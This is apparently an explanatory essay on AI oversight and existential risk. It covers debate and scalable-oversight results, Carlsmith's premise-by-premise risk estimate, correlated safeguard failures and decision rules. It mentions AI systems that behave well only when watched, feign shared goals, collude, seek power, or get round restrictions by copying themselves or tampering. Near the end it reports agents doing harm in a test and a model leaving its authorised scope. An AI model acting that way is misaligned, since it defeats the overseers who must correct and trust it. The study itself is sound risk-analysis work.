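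Nayebi (2025) explains in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* why this doesn't settle the matter. The strongest theorems about debate apply to mathematically precise questions and don't carry over when the final check is a human judgement. A later version of debate gives guarantees if the stronger system also works efficiently, but not for tasks whose computation has no record short enough for people to verify. Debate also needs a judge who is correct and unbiased about the small question at the end. A judge is much more likely to meet that standard on "Is this step of the sum right?" than on "Would this patient be better off waiting?"

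Nayebi also asks how many messages a person and a machine need to exchange before they probably agree, to within some tolerance, about the value of a task. If they start with the same beliefs, the number doesn't depend on how many states the task has. Otherwise, the number of messages his method needs grows in proportion to the number of states. A railway junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, and one with 40 has about a trillion. These totals are worst cases, because most real tasks have a structure that lets people treat similar states alike. Even so, honest, rational parties who want to agree could run out of time.

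Checking is hardest when the overseer has to confirm that something is absent. She can reject a schedule because of one double booking, but to approve it she must be confident that it has no serious faults. Some faults appear only years later, and others involve facts she doesn't know, like the physics behind the air conditioner. Testing can't fully replace her judgement because, as *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues, scores based only on observed behaviour can't distinguish a system that always complies from one that complies only when somebody may be watching.

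### How often overseers succeed

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models of different strengths compete in four oversight games and fitted curves to the results. They then calculated how often a chain of progressively stronger overseers would succeed when the final system was 400 rating points above the first overseer.

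| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of identifying hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Finding planted faults in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. They come from fitted curves and simplified games, so nobody should read them as forecasts for a real company. But with the same capability gap, oversight was five times as likely to succeed in debate as in wargames. A claim that a method works "across a large capability gap" therefore means little unless it also names the task.

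Training can be a source of error, as well as a wide gap. In the 2026 study of models trained on medical questions, the grader's mistakes became much more common as training went on. An overseer may therefore make mistakes much more often once a system has trained against her judgement than she did in a trial.

When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate overseer's vetoes can be mostly mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an overseer stops 90% of the harmful actions but also wrongly vetoes 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 actions she will stop about 50 good ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones, so although she is right about 95% of the actions, about 98% of her vetoes are mistakes. If a good action is worth 10, a machine using these figures would wait for her decision only if a harmful action would do more than about 555 worth of damage. Her colleagues may also learn to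 ignore her vetoes.

### What to ask about an oversight scheme

The hospital's managers might hear that their scheduling system is safe because "a human can always step in". Before relying on this claim, they could ask four questions.

1. What does the scheme assume about the system's goal? If the system defers because it is unsure what people want, the hospital should ask what happens when the real goal isn't among the possibilities it considers. The developers could leave the right goal off its list in a test and see whether it still stops. If deference is built in, they should ask whether it holds when interfering with the switch costs the system nothing, and whether it extends to any programs that the system creates.

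2. How large a capability gap does it allow for? The developers should say how much weaker the overseers were in their trials, on which tasks, and how quickly success fell as the gap grew. A good result at one gap is weak evidence about a larger one. The hospital would need new trials after each major upgrade.

3. How often does the overseer err, and in which direction? Missed faults and mistaken vetoes need separate figures. Nobody can count the faults that everyone missed, so the hospital should plant some known faults among the schedules. If reviewers catch all of 300 planted faults, it can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 1% of faults of that kind. This says little about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

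4. Can people act in time? The hospital should add up how long people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the system, and compare the total with how long the system needs to do lasting harm. Asking for approval before every action can be slow. If the system proposes one action a second and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, a full day's proposals would occupy 30 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If reviewers look at the waiting list only once a week, a patient whom the system wrongly removes could come to serious harm before anyone presses a button. The hospital could give them more time by making the system hold each removal for a fortnight, with the patient keeping her place in the queue until a member of staff confirms it.

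## Turning the analysis into a risk estimate and a decision

Even with good answers to all four questions, the hospital's managers still need some idea of how likely serious harm is and a rule for deciding whether to switch the system on. People who worry about superhuman optimisers in general need the same things, but the possible harm is far worse and they have no past cases to count.

### From six premises to 5%

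*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

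| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
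| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He warned that his premises were too imprecise for real forecasting and that readers should treat the numbers as very tentative. His own low and high figures were 0.1% and 40%. He gave numbers mainly so that people could see where they disagreed. Someone who accepts all of them except the third, which they put at 80%, gets about 10%. Someone persuaded by Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking would lower the fourth and fifth.

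The first two premises look much closer to settled in late 2026 than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives a risk of 9.9%. But the other numbers may also need to change, because Carlsmith chose them for systems that might have been decades away, and there is less time to make systems safe if they arrive early.

Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40% because he expects people to react to serious failures. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use much less nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He also says correction could fail if capabilities grew too fast for people to learn from mistakes, if careful developers lost out to careless ones, or if a system behaved well until it had a good chance of success.

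### Does multiplying bias the answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks the true figure is much higher. He assigns probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument, giving about 77% overall. Part of the gap between their estimates comes from disagreements about AI, but he also thinks Carlsmith's method pushes the estimate down, a problem he calls the multi-stage fallacy.

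Suppose a reader has no idea whether any of the premises is true and assigns each a probability of 50%. Multiplying these gives 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six. The second estimate is eight times lower, although the reader knows no more about AI. Even someone who assigns 90% to each of five premises ends up at 59%.

In principle, the method avoids this error because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. In practice, people find it hard to imagine how much they would learn if those premises came true. Suppose that alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend) is either hard or easy, with equal odds. If it is hard, each of three safety measures fails with a probability of 90%, and if it is easy, each fails with a probability of 10%. Each measure then has a 50% chance of failing overall, so careless multiplication gives 12.5%. The correct figure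 is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

or 36.5%. When the first measure fails, the analyst should become 90% confident that alignment is hard, and expect the second to fail 82% of the time.

A list of premises can also leave out ways to reach the conclusion. Developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith doubts that such cases make up more than half of total risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his estimate.

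He also replies that some arguments do need many things to be true. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks even the simplest case for catastrophe needs at least two separate claims, that people build advanced AI and that everyone dies as a result, and probably a third, that alignment is difficult. Experienced forecasters often break questions into steps because a vivid story can make an unlikely chain of events seem probable.

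Soares suggests also writing down what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival needs three things and each has a 50% chance, multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of survival. If someone has also calculated a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, the two add up to 25% instead of 100%, so at least one of the calculations must be wrong. Carlsmith finds this framing helpful but questions whether survival needs everything on such a list. For example, people might survive with little time to prepare if alignment turned out to be easy.

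The objection seems most useful for catching estimates that depend on how analysts divided up the question. It doesn't show that the right answer is high. Analysts should also publish a range. A commenter on *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* complains about a 2016 estimate that gave transformative AI a probability of "at least 10%" within 20 years but set no upper limit.

### Is disaster close to certain?

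In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. They are nearly certain of this conditional claim, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building one. Carlsmith's 5% takes into account the chance that nobody builds the systems by 2070. If they become possible by then, his figures imply a risk of about 8%, which is the number to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

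Much of the disagreement is about whether people will get useful warnings. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares says that working out 90% of a world-changing technology doesn't give a system 90% of the technology's effects. He therefore expects few systems to be capable of doing a trillion dollars' worth of damage but incapable of disempowering humanity. Carlsmith answers that many technologies improved gradually. For example, the first powered aeroplane flights in 1903 covered only hundreds of feet, and aeroplanes didn't cross the Atlantic until years later. Soares adds that developers might ignore even a clear warning, much as governments did not ban risky virus research after Covid-19.

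Some reviewers of the book make an objection similar to Carlsmith's. They say its argument needs a sharp break between systems people can learn from and systems they can't correct, and that the book doesn't show there will be one. If the change is gradual, developers can study failures in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Defenders reply that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over, because a system that could take control would be in a situation nobody had tested.

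The other main objection is that nobody understands these systems well enough to be so confident. A commenter on Soares's piece finds his picture plausible but sees no decisive argument that training will strongly tend to produce wrong goals in the systems people will actually build. The commenter also thinks claims about systems nobody yet knows how to build can't support confident beliefs either way.

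We can sometimes be confident of a result without knowing the details. An amateur who builds a rocket without understanding how rockets work should expect it to fail, even if he can't say which part will break. But that confidence comes from a long record of failed rockets, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to take the risk very seriously, but they would need to answer both objections to justify near-certainty.

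### Why evidence is hard to get

Nobody should run an experiment to find out whether a superhuman optimiser kills everyone, and even indirect tests may require building more powerful systems. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether a mathematical model could answer the question instead. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true.

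They compare the problem to an argument about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If somebody says it will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't test the claim, however accurate it is in other ways. Similarly, a model can test the usual argument for extinction only if it has the features that the argument relies on:

- "Human", "happy" and "harm" can't be basic labels in the model, because the argument says that people will fail to define such things exactly.
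- The agent can change or dismantle almost anything, because the argument says it will want the resources.
- Some outcome in the model has to represent human extinction.
- There has to be at least one way around the agent's restrictions, such as working through other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using facts its designers didn't know.

To prove anything, experts would also need to find the agent's best strategies in the model. The real world has every feature on the list but is far too complicated to solve this way. The railway junction is simple enough to solve by hand, but its table labels the crash directly and states the crash's value to people, its agent can't dismantle the track, and nothing in it represents extinction. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that every feature on the list makes a model harder to solve. If so, the danger might be real but undetectable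 by present scientific methods.

A sceptic can fairly complain that this protects the hypothesis from being tested, though it also prevents anyone from citing a simple model as proof of danger. Suppose an experiment on current systems would give a reassuring result 90% of the time if the danger is real, and 95% of the time if it isn't. After a reassuring result, someone who thought the danger was 10% likely should lower that to 9.5%, and someone who thought it was 90% likely should lower that to 89.5%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree almost as much as before. So anyone who is very confident in either direction is relying mostly on informal argument and should say so.

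Kovarik and colleagues allow that people may be able to study parts of the problem separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does something like this, dividing the case for existential risk into claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. One claim is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test it without building a system that could take over the world, and the result affects how much they can trust their other tests.

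### What a catastrophe argument has to explain

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that an argument for catastrophe has to name a mechanism that starts the harm, a path by which it has real effects, and a reason why the safeguards fail. Describing a capable system and a bad outcome isn't enough. An argument that the result would be permanent also has to explain why people couldn't recover.

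The hospital can apply these requirements on a small scale. The mechanism might be that the system scores better when patients drop off the waiting list. The path is the system's permission to edit the list, and the safeguard fails because reviewers look only at average waits, which improve. These three points fully explain how patients could be harmed, but explaining how extinction could follow would take further steps, each with its own evidence.

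An analyst can reasonably ask defenders of the extinction argument what resources the system could reach and why people couldn't cut it off, but not for its exact plan. Nobody could have named the moves by which Deep Blue would beat Kasparov, yet predictions about Deep Blue still relied on knowing that it had a full set of pieces and a legal way to move them. The same standard should apply to claims of safety, so anyone who says that people will notice in time should also explain how that would happen.

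Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction, but they do show how to account for recovery. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E a permanent loss such as extinction, and Q the chance of avoiding E if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers cases such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence with no sudden disaster. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, Q is 80% and the last term is 1%, the total is 3%.

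Q, the recovery rate, can be misleading on its own. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a mild catastrophe, which becomes permanent one time in 20, and a 2% chance of a severe one, which becomes permanent half the time. Ignoring the last term, the total risk is 1.4% and Q is 86%. If a new safeguard prevents all the mild catastrophes, the total risk falls to 1%, but Q also falls, to 50%, because only the severe kind is left. An official who watched only Q would think the safeguard had made things worse.

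Researchers can measure some smaller quantities directly, such as how often overseers detect a given kind of dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they then stop it. If overseers detect 90% of cases in time and stop 80% of those, they prevent 72% of all cases. As with other oversight trials, these figures may not hold for a much more capable system.

### Safeguards that fail together

Most developers rely on several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

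Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three 5% of the time. Each safeguard can still have a 10% failure rate overall if it fails about 5.3% of the time when the shared cause is absent. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which is 50 times higher than before. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each one fails 10% of the time in both cases.

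| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with the shared cause | 5% |
| The same three and a fourth of the same kind | 5% |
| The same three and an unrelated one that fails 30% of the time | 1.5% |

The unrelated safeguard is three times less reliable than the others, but adding it helps far more than adding another of the same kind. At the hospital, a nurse, a manager and an automatic alarm might all check the system using the same database. If the system has altered the records, all three will miss the change. A clerk who phones a few patients each week will miss many problems, but altering the database won't change what patients tell her.

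*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much the main alignment methods tend to fail together. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. To see which case is closer to the truth, the paper checks seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, including sudden jumps in capability, systems that pretend to share people's goals, and systems that collude with each other.

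The three methods that need the fewest resources are training a system on people's ratings of its answers, training it on ratings from an AI that follows written rules, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions could defeat all three methods, so combining them may add much less protection than it seems to.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate may expose a system that is only pretending to share people's goals, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty, has roughly the opposite strengths. Both could still fail if a system learned good behaviour in training and applied it wrongly elsewhere. Of the seven methods in the analysis, only "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and answers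 questions without pursuing goals of its own, avoids that problem there. It would probably be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so developers would have a strong incentive not to use it.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than measured failure rates. Some of the judgements are doubtful. One concerns iterated amplification, in which a person divides a task into parts for weaker AIs and trains a stronger system on the results. Their table lists it as not prone to deception or collusion, but their discussion says it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring, testing before release, and governance, which may be the layers least like the others. So nobody can put their results into the formula above. Their analysis does, however, suggest asking a developer who claims to have many layers of protection what single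 cause could defeat them all.

### Four rules for deciding

A decision requires more than an estimate. Suppose the hospital can give its system full control of the waiting list, give it control but delay every removal by two weeks, or not use the system. The table shows invented values for each choice.

| Choice | If the goal is right | If the goal is seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | 100 | −1,000 |
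| Control with a delay | 60 | −50 |
| No system | 0 | 0 |

Under the expected-value rule, the managers weight the value of each result by its probability. If there is a 5% chance that the goal is seriously wrong, full control is worth 45, the delay 54.5, and no system 0, so they choose the delay. The rule uses all the information they have and makes them state their assumptions. It also shows when a disagreement about probabilities doesn't affect the decision. The delay is the best choice for any probability between about 4% and 55%, so a manager who says 5% and one who says 50% can agree to delay.

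The weakness of an expected-value calculation is that a huge loss can outweigh everything else, even when it is very unlikely. If the loss from a wrong goal were a million instead of a thousand, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it would cancel out the whole benefit of full control. The decision would then depend on whether the chance was one in ten thousand or one in a million, and usually nobody knows.

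Worst-case planning doesn't use probabilities. The managers compare the worst result of each choice and pick the one whose worst result is least bad, which here means doing without the system. This makes sense when the worst result is unbearable and the probabilities are guesswork. But the answer depends on which disasters the managers think of. If they remembered that patients can also die on a badly run waiting list, and valued the worst result of having no system at −80, the rule would favour the delay. The rule also ignores benefits, however likely they are.

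A threshold rule forbids any choice whose chance of serious harm is above a fixed limit, such as 1%. The managers can set the limit before they know how much money or prestige is at stake, and an outsider can check whether they kept to it. But the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and small risks add up if many hospitals each accept one. The rule is also only as reliable as the managers' estimate of the chance of harm. Where the 2e bound applies, it limits the loss without the managers having to estimate the chance of a wrong goal.

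The last rule is to prefer choices that people can undo. Suppose the managers run the system with the delay for a year, and this trial has an 80% chance of revealing a seriously wrong goal if there is one. If it reveals none, the probability of a wrong goal falls from 5% to about 1%. That is below the 4% at which full control becomes the better choice, so the managers would have good reason to extend the system's powers. If the trial had only a 10% chance of revealing a wrong goal, a clean year would lower the probability only to 4.5%, and they should keep the delay. A trial is therefore much less useful if the system can tell that it is on trial, because it is then less likely to reveal a wrong goal.

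Choices can also become harder to undo over time. If the hospital stops training staff to run the waiting list, after ten years it may still be able to switch the system off but have nobody who can do the work without it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping such expertise, along with workable alternatives, so that people can still take back what they have delegated.

For most decisions about powerful systems, favouring reversible options seems the best starting point, since it needs less precise probabilities than expected value and doesn't forbid everything that could go badly. This approach fails when one mistake would be permanent, and a strict risk threshold is then safer because it doesn't depend on being able to correct a mistake.

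Whichever rule they use, planners have to count every serious kind of harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many ways of making a highly capable system do what people want also make it more useful to people with terrible aims. In a hypothetical case, better alignment might lower the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3% to 7%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls only from 13% to 11%, even though the takeover risk falls by more than half. A report that covered only takeover would miss the increase in misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off depends on the method and the setting, and that the risk of misuse could be reduced by controls on what systems can do and, especially, by good governance.

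OpenAI's choices in September 2026 resemble two of these rules. It proposed requiring a safety case before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The requirement works like a threshold that the developer has to show it has met. Requiring the case before training rather than before release makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents did harm during a test. It matters who judges the case, because a developer that has already paid for the computers has a strong reason to find its own argument convincing.

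OpenAI also shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI can reverse that decision whenever it has better evidence, whereas it could not have undone any harm that followed a release. But withholding a model limits only public use, so the company still needs internal safeguards if staff keep running it.
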